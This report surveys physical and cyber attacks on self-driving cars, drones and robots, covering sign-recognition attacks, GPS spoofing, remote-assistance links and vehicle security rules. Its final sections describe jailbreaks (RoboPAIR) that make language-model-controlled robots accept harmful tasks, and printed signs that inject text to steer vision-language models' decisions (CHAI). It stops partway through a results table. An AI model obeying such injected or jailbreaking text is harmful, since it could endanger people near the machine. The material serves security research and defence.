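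Even an error that reaches the planner may do no damage. Missing a stop sign doesn't matter if the car's map already includes the sign, or if the car stops for the vehicle in front. At a busy junction, a missed sign could cause a collision. An attacker who places an object by the road can make the car miss the sign but can't control the traffic, so the attack's measured success rate is higher than the rate of accidents it would cause.

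### Sensor fusion as a defence

Combining sensors offers some protection because an attack designed for one often has no effect on another. For example, a patch that hides a car from a camera does not change the time a laser pulse takes to return from the car's bumper.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software resolves disagreement between the two. Suppose an attack fools the camera 80% of the time and never affects the lidar. If the car treats anything that either sensor detects as an obstacle, the attack can never hide a real object, but it can create a false one 80% of the time. The car will also brake for many harmless reflections. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents the attack from creating false objects but lets it hide real ones 80% of the time. Real systems generally weigh the confidence of each detection instead, but they face the same trade-off.

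Fusion can fail when an attack affects several sensors together, and researchers have built physical objects that mislead a camera and a lidar at once. It can also fail when only one sensor is attacked. Other researchers targeted the lidar alone, with false points chosen to make its reading dominate the combined result. Khan and colleagues describe fusion as a new dependency because an attacker can target the method that reconciles the sensors' readings.

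Few researchers have tested how common such failures are. Zhang and colleagues found that only four of 59 attacks on detection or positioning had been evaluated against a system with fusion, which is one of a vehicle's main protections. The published success rates for the other 55 do not show whether those attacks would work against fusion.

Sensors can also check each other when a vehicle works out its own position. A vehicle can estimate how far it has moved by matching successive lidar scans, so false points injected with a laser can make its estimated position drift. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this even in detailed surroundings such as city streets, where earlier attacks often failed. The paper also presented a defence that detected the attacks and greatly reduced the drift by comparing the lidar's estimate with motion sensors, which a laser aimed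 at the lidar does not affect. Motion sensors accumulate errors, so they are better for checking sudden changes than for replacing lidar permanently. Both the attack and the defence ran on research software.

Other defences use data from a single sensor. Developers can train a detector on attacked images, or check whether a detected object moves in a physically plausible way and blocks laser pulses as a solid object would. Software that monitors steering and braking can catch large or persistent errors, whatever their cause, but is less useful against subtle ones.

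### Thirty attempts to hide a sign from production cars

Most evidence that a few stickers can make a car miss a stop sign came from research models until Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four production car models. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers name five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, as agreed with the makers, do not reveal which four they tested.

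The researchers selected the three published methods that had already hidden signs from models they were not designed on. The code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt each method with advice from its inventors and designed one version on each of two research models. This made the attacks a black-box test of the cars' own software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one car that recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign. Testing six attack versions on five pairs makes 30 combinations.

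The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations of car and altered sign, 28 attacks never worked and two worked in all three runs. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised speed-limit signs under attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

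The success rates reported in the original papers did not reliably predict which attack would work. One of the two successful attacks used a method with a reported success rate below 20%. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had also shown it working on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Someone who wants to hide a sign from passing traffic would therefore have trouble predicting which cars, if any, would miss it, though the average across cars understates the risk for the vulnerable model.

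Three runs are too few to establish the rate for any one combination. An attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 16. The overall finding is much stronger, because 84 of the 90 runs failed. The tested brands account for up to a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The researchers reported their results to all the carmakers involved, which may have changed their software since the tests.

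### Why a car can remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars they tested stored a sign and its position until they had passed that position, which is one likely reason for the low rate. They parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still displayed the sign, although ordinary tracking usually keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

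This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise and store it. Faking a sign becomes easier, because one false recognition is enough. Suppose there are *n* such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a sign = *p*^*n*

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

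With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, hiding works with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Faking works with probability 1 − 0.1^10, which is 99.99999999%. A researcher who reports only the average success at each moment would give both attacks a rate of 90%.

The number of moments, *n*, is roughly *d* / (*vt*), where *d* is the distance over which the camera can recognise the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time the car needs to store the sign. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so ten moments would mean storing a sign in just over a fifth of a second. The experiments showed only that one second is enough. If the cars need the full second, *n* is about two and hiding works 81% of the time in this example.

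The low speed on the roof probably made it harder to hide a sign than it would be on a road, because a car at 5 miles an hour has six times as long to recognise the sign as one at 30. The 6.67% might therefore understate how often these attacks would succeed in normal traffic, though the study did not test this.

Successive moments are not independent either, because the car's camera records the same sticker in much the same light. If they were perfectly linked, so that the attack worked at all of them or at none, hiding and faking would both succeed 90% of the time. The true figures for this example probably lie between the two extremes. Each of the 30 combinations gave the same result in all three of its runs, which suggests that the outcome depends much more on the particular car and sign than on chance.

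Memory cannot explain the whole pattern, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that missed stop signs had it. Some production software may be harder to fool with an attack designed on a research model.

Wang and colleagues also applied a version of these formulas to research models. When they knew the target model, one hiding method succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of keeping the sign hidden for the whole approach was 6.6%. It worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres and in 10% of frames at five to ten metres. When attacks were transferred to models the attacker did not know, the three methods averaged 39.1% by frame and 12.6% for the whole approach. Part of the gap between the results in published papers and those on production cars therefore comes from defining success differently.

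### Faking a sign

The formulas predict that production cars should be easier to deceive by showing them a false sign than by hiding a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports this with tests on sign-recognition systems from two leading car brands. The researchers designed images that the cars would recognise as signs but most people would not. They drove each car past the images ten times per scenario, clearing its memory between runs. The cars displayed a speed limit or a warning about children crossing in 97% of runs, although the researchers had no access to the cars' software. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the images contained a real sign.

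The 97% measures what appeared on the dashboard. Many cars only display the speed limit to the driver, and a driver who sees "5 km/h" on a main road will probably ignore it. A car that adjusts its speed to match signs could slow down, but the test did not measure this.

The same study shows that fooling a detector does not always change how a car drives. An older fake stop sign fooled the detector it was designed for in 98.6% of test images, but it never stopped the car in ten runs of a driving simulator, because it worked only at short range, too late to affect the car. The newer sign made the simulated car stop every time. These results come from research software, so they do not establish that the two production cars would have braked.

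Comparing the two studies directly would exaggerate the advantage of faking, because they used different cars and the newer attack may be better. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using a hiding attack and a faking attack from the same earlier paper. On unfamiliar research models, they estimated that hiding would succeed in 12.4% of approaches and faking in 64.2%.

### Drones that follow a person

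Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically. The software draws a box around the person in the camera image, then steers to keep the box centred and the same size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone moves closer. There are far fewer steps between perception and movement than in a self-driving car, because the size of one box can directly determine where the drone flies.

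*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with umbrellas printed with patterns that made the box shrink, so the drone approached as though the person were moving away. It tested three products, with ten flights each, without access to the makers' software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres in 60% and within 6 metres in 30%; no crashes |
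| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Crashed in 80% |

The 9-metre limit is the range of the net gun that the researchers used to capture the Mini 4 Pro in a demonstration. With only ten flights, a measured rate of 60% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the results do not establish that the HoverAir is easier to crash than the Neo. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has a check on its tracker that the two lighter drones lack. Its obstacle sensors, which face in all directions, may be a simpler explanation for why it did not crash.

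As with the traffic signs, attacks worked better on models the researchers knew. On research trackers, their best designs brought the drone within half a metre in every test, though for safety a person carried the drone by hand and moved it according to the tracker's output. Only one of the patterns worked on the commercial drones. A published anomaly detector failed to catch the attack at any setting, even one sensitive enough to raise alarms during normal tracking. The detector looks for inconsistent readings, but the attacks made the box shrink consistently.

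The person holding the umbrella might have a legitimate reason, such as stopping a stalker's drone, or might be trying to escape a police drone that is lawfully following them. Xie and colleagues told the drone makers about the weakness before publishing. A maker could add a sensor as a second measure of distance, so that a shrinking box alone would not bring the drone closer. Such sensors add weight and cost, which matters most for the smallest drones.

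### Real vehicles, research software

An experiment that shows a real car may be testing a research model rather than the carmaker's own software. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a full-size Audi covered in printed camouflage. The researchers photographed it with six cameras and ran the images through research models. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), the researchers used a Tesla Model 3 only to carry a roof camera, which filmed a closed road whose surface they had altered. They fed the footage to a research model that draws road boundaries.

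These experiments are more realistic than editing an image on a computer because they include real light, distance and printing. But they leave out the maker's own detector and any memory, fusion or planning that follows it. The table groups the physical tests by the software that interpreted the scene.

| Test | Software under test | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding traffic signs, 2024 | Four production cars | Sign missing from the car's display |
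| Faking traffic signs, 2025 | Two production cars | False sign on the car's display |
| Umbrella against following drones, 2025 | Three consumer drones | Distance reached, or a crash |
| Lidar position-finding, March 2026 | Research software | Error in estimated position |
| Altered road surface, May 2026 | Research mapping model | Wrong road boundaries in the model's output |
| Camouflaged car, October 2026 | Research camera models | Errors in detecting the car |

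Only the drone test measured how a production machine moved. Both tests on production cars measured only what the display showed, and all three 2026 experiments used research software. None of these tests measured how often a robotaxi with cameras, lidar and radar would leave its lane or hit something. Robotaxi companies can run such tests privately, but outside researchers can seldom rent a robotaxi for testing.

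### Stepping in front of a robotaxi

People can also stop a robotaxi without fooling its perception, by standing in front of it. The car correctly detects a person and stops, as its designers intended. A better detector does not prevent this attack and may even make it more reliable.

In September 2026 someone filmed a man jumping out from behind a pole in front of a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. Carscoops' *PSA* reports that the car stopped each time and that a Jeep briefly got stuck behind it. Anyone who tries this depends on the car to brake and on every driver behind it to pay attention.

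Traffic cones have a similar effect and do not require anyone to stay in the road. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing cones on their bonnets, and the cars did not move until someone removed the cones. In Denver in 2026, a man repeatedly stopped Waymo cars by pulling in front of them, then put cones around them and threw eggs. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports more than 30 incidents. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports seven eggings in October and a total cost to Waymo of about $2,000. The district attorney's office had brought no charges by late November, because it saw no damage and therefore no crime.

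A traffic cone conventionally means that the road is closed. The car correctly perceives a real cone but cannot check whether the person who put it there had authority to close the road. Human drivers cannot check either, but they can notice signs of a prank, such as a man with a box of eggs. An operator could let its cars drive around suspicious cones, but a car might then drive into a trench.

An attack on a driverless car is more dangerous when someone is inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports Sherman Watson's account of riding in a Waymo in San Francisco in May when two people attacked it. The car stayed still for about ten minutes while the attackers shattered the windscreen in front of him. Watson could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. A human driver might have tried to drive away, but could have injured people close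 to the car. The car's cameras would have recorded the attack, but Waymo refused to give Watson the footage.

Robotaxis also misjudge road closures when nobody is trying to deceive them. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, roughly its whole fleet, after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November California's regulator banned Waymo from the state's freeways over work-zone incursions, which it called an imminent hazard to public safety, and the company paused freeway rides in every city (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

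## Positioning signals, radio links, remote staff and software updates

Vehicles and drones receive input through several channels besides the sensors that observe their surroundings, including satellite signals, control links, owners' apps and software updates. A robotaxi stopped at a row of traffic cones, for example, can request advice from a person in an office over a mobile network. An outsider can attack such a channel by forging messages or blocking them. Cryptography largely prevents forgery, because the vehicle can check that a message came from someone who holds the right secret key, but a strong enough transmitter can still drown out genuine messages.

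### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of sending, and the receiver converts the travel time into a distance. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its clock. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny shift in timing can move the calculated position by several streets.

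GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground weaker than the background radio noise, so a nearby transmitter needs little power to jam them. A receiver can pick out the signals only because it has the pattern to look for. The civil pattern is public, so a transmitter can also imitate civil signals. Armed forces use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge. Europe's Galileo system has digitally signed its civil navigation data since July 2025, but this helps only receivers that check the signature, and the signature does not prove when a signal was sent.

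Aviation has the best records of interference, because airliners log their flight data. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, uses records from more than 300 operators to map where interference occurs. IATA found that GPS signal losses rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to AIN's *EASA and IATA Target 220% Spike in GPS Interference* (2025). In July 2026 EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, revised its safety bulletin on interference because jamming and spoofing were becoming more severe and more sophisticated.

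Incident counts differ enormously. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data showing more than 430,000 cases of jamming and spoofing in 2024, while RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites an EASA count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing. The larger figure includes jamming and probably comes from automatic records, while the smaller one seems to include only reported incidents. The RNT Foundation article also mentions a belief that spoofing is 50 times more frequent than reports suggest.

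None of these figures covers cars or drones. According to EASA's *Protecting the backbone of aviation*, much of the interference occurs near conflict zones, where it is often a side effect of military jamming. But GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* reports almost 2,000 incidents since 2023 at Indian airports, including Mumbai and Bengaluru, which are far from any front line.

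### What limits the damage

A vehicle does not have to accept every satellite fix. Its Kalman filter predicts the next position from the last one and the inertial sensors, and many designs reject a fix that is too far from the prediction. This catches a sudden jump of 200 metres. The inertial sensors can also bridge a gap in the signal, but only briefly. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after time *t* is

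error = ½*bt*²

If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is half a metre after ten seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

A false position that drifts gradually is harder to reject than one that jumps, because each reading looks plausible. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) simulated such an attack on the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo, which combines satellite, inertial and lidar data. With the best attack settings, the position error was large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts. The simulation used recorded sensor data, so it showed a weakness in one method of combining sensors but did not test whether a working robotaxi, which also detects kerbs and obstacles, would crash.

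Robotaxis have more backup ways to find their position than drones do. A robotaxi can match its surroundings to its stored map, measure distance from its wheel rotations, and stop if the results disagree. A small drone has no wheels on the ground, moves with the wind, and may fly over fields or water with few landmarks. If it loses its position, it may drift or have to land. It also needs a known position to return home automatically, which is the usual fallback when the control link fails.

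In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering over a test range in New Mexico. The drone descended until a safety pilot took manual control, as Kerns, Shepard and colleagues describe in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014). Forty-six drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour in October 2018, and the organisers blamed jamming.

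In 2019, Regulus Cyber tested a Tesla Model 3 that was following a planned route with driver assistance. False satellite signals made the car slow down and leave the road at the wrong place. Regulus sells protection against spoofing, so it had a commercial interest in the result, and Tesla has changed its software many times since. No comparable public test of a robotaxi seems to exist.

### Drone control links

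The pilot of a small drone usually depends on two radio links, one carrying commands to the drone and the other carrying its camera picture back. Pairing the drone with its controller lets it reject commands from other controllers. Many links also hop between frequencies many times a second, which makes them harder to jam.

The war in Ukraine has tested these protections in combat. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* notes that the frequency-hopping pattern on Ukraine's cheap drones is predictable enough that an attacker could in theory forge commands, but that Russian units have had far more success jamming a wide band with noise. The video link remains a weak point for both sides because the pilot steers by the picture. *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023) puts Ukraine's losses at roughly 10,000 drones a month and names electronic warfare as a major cause.

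Both sides responded by removing the radio link. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable that carries commands and video as it flies. Russia began using such drones in spring 2024, according to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, and Ukraine, which at first saw little need for them, followed. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that some cables are as long as 50 kilometres. Without a radio link, the drone is also hard to detect. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* notes that the drone's electronics give off only very weak signals, and that current ways of interfering with the link require physical access to the cable. The Atlantic Council lists defences that do not target the link, such as shotguns and physical barriers, with radar and acoustic sensors to give warning.

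The cable and its spool add weight, and the cable can snag or break, so some makers have kept the radio and made it harder to jam. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes Russian drones with mesh modems from Chinese suppliers. These modems pass messages from one drone to another, so a signal can often get around a jammed area.

Drones can also be built to finish the flight alone. The operator marks a target in the video, and software on board tracks it and steers towards it, even if jamming or low altitude cuts the link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar (2025) estimates that this raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, so some of the difference may be due to better pilots or easier targets.

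Each design leaves a different opening for attack and gives the operator a different chance to intervene.

| Design | What an opponent can still do to the link or guidance | Can the operator call off the flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio | Jam it; forge commands if the check on the sender is weak | Yes, while the link works |
| Mesh radio | Jam it, with more effort | Usually |
| Fibre-optic cable | Cut the cable | Yes, until the cable breaks |
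| Guidance on board after the link is lost | Mislead the camera | No |

An operator who has lost contact with a self-guided drone cannot stop it if a bus drives into its path or the tracker switches to the wrong vehicle. The drone also relies more on its camera, so physical attacks that can mislead the tracker matter more. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming may accept these risks, but a delivery company flying over a city has much less reason to, because it rarely faces deliberate jamming and would be liable for an accident that an operator could have prevented.

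### What robotaxi remote staff can command

In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the US Senate's commerce committee that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) quotes him as saying that "they do not remotely drive the vehicles". A day earlier, Senator Edward Markey had written to seven companies to warn that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026).

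The companies describe much weaker powers in their answers, with one partial exception. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that it allows its staff only to give information and advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). The table also draws on the other companies' replies and on figures they later gave the senator's staff.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay on the link |
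|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Only a short move at 2 mph to get a stopped car off a fast road; never used outside training by February 2026 | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Change the route or destination, nudge the car, lock or unlock doors, restart systems | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No | Not disclosed |
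| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | No | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. A car sends a question when it encounters an ambiguous situation, software assigns an agent trained for that kind of question, and the car decides whether to use the answer. Agents do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's letter to the senator adds that the car resolves most questions itself before an agent replies.

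Agents log in with a hardware security key or similar device, and the car and the company's servers authenticate each other over an encrypted link. Tesla describes similar checks, and also requires the car to be stationary before an operator starts driving it. These measures make it hard for an outsider to pose as an agent. A dishonest agent or someone with a stolen login could still do harm, but at Waymo the account would work only for the tasks its owner had qualified for. To control thousands of cars, an attacker would more likely need to break into the servers behind the agents than take over an office.

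*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats delay as a serious risk and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about four metres in that time. Delay matters much less when a robotaxi only requests advice, because the car keeps driving itself or waits. It could matter at Tesla, although a car going 10 miles an hour travels only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often staff intervene, but Hubbard's count from California data, about four remote-assistance stops per 100 Waymo rides, gives some idea.

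A wrong answer from remote staff can lead a car to drive unsafely even when the link is secure. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then queried a remote agent on whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, records no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo had issued a recall a month earlier to update the software of 3,067 cars after similar incidents.

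The agent was in Michigan and the car was standing still, so neither a slow link nor the lack of an American driving licence seems likely to have played a part, though the senator's report raises both possibilities. The incident does cast doubt on the companies' claim that their cars reject unsafe advice. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, but it has much less to check an answer against when it asked because its perception was uncertain. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi may count as a car under human supervision while it waits for help. That stretches the term for most requests, but in Austin the agent's answer determined what the car did.

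Removing the channel to remote staff would have drawbacks too. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Requests can also overwhelm the staff without any attack. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that replies were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. If a Waymo car loses the link altogether, it is designed to keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over.

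### Apps, accounts and updates

Many owners can use a phone app to unlock their car, start it or find it on a map. The app sends the command to the maker's servers, which check the owner's account and pass the command to the car. The car accepts the command because it comes from the maker, so an error in the server's check can let a stranger send the same commands as the owner.

In 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found such an error in a Kia website for dealers. With only a car's number plate, they could have located, unlocked or started any of millions of Kias, but not steered or braked them. Kia fixed the flaw before the researchers published, and said nobody had used it maliciously.

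In May 2024, strangers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in American homes, drove them around and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. Ecovacs blamed passwords that the owners had reused on other sites and that attackers had already obtained. Security researchers had also reported flaws in the robots, so the passwords may not be the whole explanation. In either case, the robots obeyed what appeared to be an authorised user, so the attackers did not need a language model or a false image.

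A software update can change everything a vehicle does, so the maker signs it with a secret key, and the vehicle installs it only if the signature matches. This stops a stranger from sending a false update, but it doesn't show that the software works properly. In October 2025, a genuine update from Jeep's maker, Stellantis, caused some hybrid Jeeps to lose power while people were driving them. An attacker could also pass the check by stealing the key or altering the code before the maker signed it, though no such attack on a car fleet is publicly known.

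### What carmakers have to analyse

Every channel described so far appears in some form in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, and an authority must renew the certificate at least every three years. For each type of vehicle, the maker must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that includes outside systems connected to the vehicle. The assessment must consider every threat in an annex, along with any other relevant risk. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle. After approval, the maker must report at least once a year on new attacks and whether its defences still work.

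The annex lists abuse by staff, break-ins at the maker's servers, false satellite messages, misuse of remote functions and theft of the keys that sign updates. Its standard remedy for false messages is that the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". That works for an update or a command from the maker, but most civil satellite signals carry no signature to verify. Where the listed defence is insufficient, the rule requires another suitable one, so a maker could compare satellite positions with inertial sensor readings and a map.

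The annex also lists interference with sensors, but has no separate entry for altered road signs. A manufacturer has to include those under the general duty to consider other relevant risks, which leaves more to its judgment.

The regulation does not specify a method of analysis. Most makers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard whose requirements closely match the regulation, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. An engineer using the standard identifies what needs protection, such as the integrity of the position estimate, and describes how someone could damage it. The engineer then rates the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, traces the possible attack paths, and rates the feasibility of each. A common way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. Harm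 and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the maker decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

These ratings are judgments, and new research can quickly make them outdated. An attack that took a specialist months may become easy when someone publishes a tool, so the regulation requires makers to keep the assessment current. The carmaker remains responsible for risks from its suppliers, and the standard has a chapter on dividing that work between them.

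Regulation 155 has covered new vehicle types in the European Union since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* gives 1 June 2026 as the date it began to apply to new types in Great Britain. The United States does not apply the regulation. American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. Starting with model year 2027, a separate US rule bars certain connected-car software with links to China or Russia.

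### Rules for drones and home robots

Regulation 155 does not cover drones, for which the European Union sets requirements by class in Delegated Regulation 2019/945. For example, a class C2 drone, which weighs less than 4 kilograms, must protect its control link against unauthorised access unless it is tethered. If the link is lost, the drone must have a predictable way to recover it or to end the flight with less danger to people below. It must also broadcast its identity and warn the pilot about restricted zones. For riskier flights, the operator needs a risk assessment that considers the failure of outside services such as satellite positioning. The class requirements do not oblige the maker to carry out a threat analysis as broad as a carmaker's or to use signed satellite signals.

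The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly fills the gap. Since September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also assess cyber risks and provide security updates. The act covers home robots and probably most consumer drones, but excludes cars that fall under the vehicle rules.

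American drone rules focus on where people fly and who made the aircraft. Most drones must broadcast an identification signal, which helps the authorities find the pilot but does not protect the control link. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones on national security grounds, though some were later exempted. The ban treats the maker, who controls the app, the servers and the updates, as a possible attacker. Drones that the commission had already approved remain legal to fly, so many DJI aircraft still depend on the company's software.

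## Vehicles, drones and robots controlled by language models

A maker can also open a new input channel without adding hardware, by having a language model interpret what a machine's camera and microphone already pick up. Machines that move usually need a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text together and responds with text or actions. Such a model can handle scenes that nobody programmed for, such as a hand-painted diversion sign. It also reads any other writing in view, so a stranger can use a printed sign to feed text to a machine whose cameras previously provided only measurements.

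### What language models control in late 2026

Many language models in cars still have no influence on the driving. Tesla put Grok, a chatbot from another of Elon Musk's companies, into its cars in July 2025, and at first it could only talk. It later gained control of the navigation route, and Electrek reports that the summer 2026 update also lets it make calls, play music, adjust the climate control and open the glovebox. As late as April, Tesla stated on its support page that Grok issues no commands to the vehicle. Separate software, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD), does the steering and braking. An attacker who hijacked Grok through a web page, as has happened to other assistants, could probably do no worse to the journey than change the destination.

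Tesla plans to connect Grok to FSD. In July 2026, a driver wrote that he wanted to tell FSD in ordinary speech which driveway to enter, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it", according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). At the time, drivers who wanted FSD to take a different turning sometimes had to switch on the indicator early as a hint. With Grok connected, they could ask for a left turn at the next stop sign or a parking space away from other cars. Musk had said in June to expect the feature in about three months, but Tesla had set no official date when the article appeared.

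Chinese carmakers moved sooner. In September 2025, Li Auto began sending customers' cars a driving model that accepts spoken requests to change speed or lane, or to pull over. The driving model XPeng announced in November 2025 instead goes from images to actions without first describing the scene in words. This leaves no written plan for text in the scene to alter, though a model that learned to drive among road signs may still react to the words on them.

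A car that takes spoken driving commands receives user input much like a chatbot, and it has to determine whose speech to accept. Its microphone picks up the driver, the children, the radio and anyone leaning in at the window. A driver who notices the car following a wrong command can brake, but a robotaxi has no driver.

Makers can recover some of the safety of a fixed command list by limiting the words that reach the model. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studied driving models that reason in words before acting, and attacked them with text that kept its meaning but had corrupted spelling or formatting. Its defence converts the text to lower case, strips unusual characters and matches each word to a small fixed vocabulary before the model receives it. This greatly reduced the attacks' success and added almost no delay. But a small vocabulary also limits what people can ask for, and a phrase like "the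 driveway with the blue gate" may be lost in the conversion.

Language models have taken on more control of robots than of cars. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) had a language model plan kitchen errands for a one-armed wheeled robot by choosing from skills the robot had already learned. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which builds on the Gemini 2.0 language model and turns camera images and ordinary requests directly into movements. The company also adapted it to Apollo, a humanoid robot that Mercedes-Benz was already testing in its factories. These examples show that the kind of model behind a chat assistant can also control a body, though not that such robots are in wide use. Few strangers may enter a car factory, but its shelves, boxes and walls are covered in writing that a robot's cameras can see.

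### Users who jailbreak a robot

Researchers first attacked these machines through the operator's own commands. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that automatically writes requests meant to make a robot accept tasks it should refuse, such as driving into people. They tested it on a research driving model, a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o as its planner, and the Go2, a robot dog already sold by the Chinese company Unitree. RoboPAIR often succeeded on every task.

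The models involved date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since strengthened refusal training considerably. RoboPAIR also requires access to the channel that carries the operator's commands. Someone with that access and bad intentions could do much of the same harm with an ordinary remote-controlled machine, which has no refusal training to bypass. A stranger who can only put up a sign has no such alternative, so sign attacks give strangers more new ability than RoboPAIR gave operators.

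### Printed signs that changed a machine's decision

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs on three systems. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose the safer of two roofs. A driving system called DriveLM had to decide what a car should do next in a street scene. A drone using a tracker called CloudTrack had to find a particular car, such as a missing police vehicle, and the attacker put a sign on a decoy car. In each case a vision-language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the small open-weight InternVL2.5, made the decision. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

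The researchers designed each sign on one set of images and then tested it on images they had held back. The table shows the share of images on which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Task | GPT-4o, design images | GPT-4o, new images | GPT-4o, new images, no sign | InternVL, new images | InternVL, new images, no sign |
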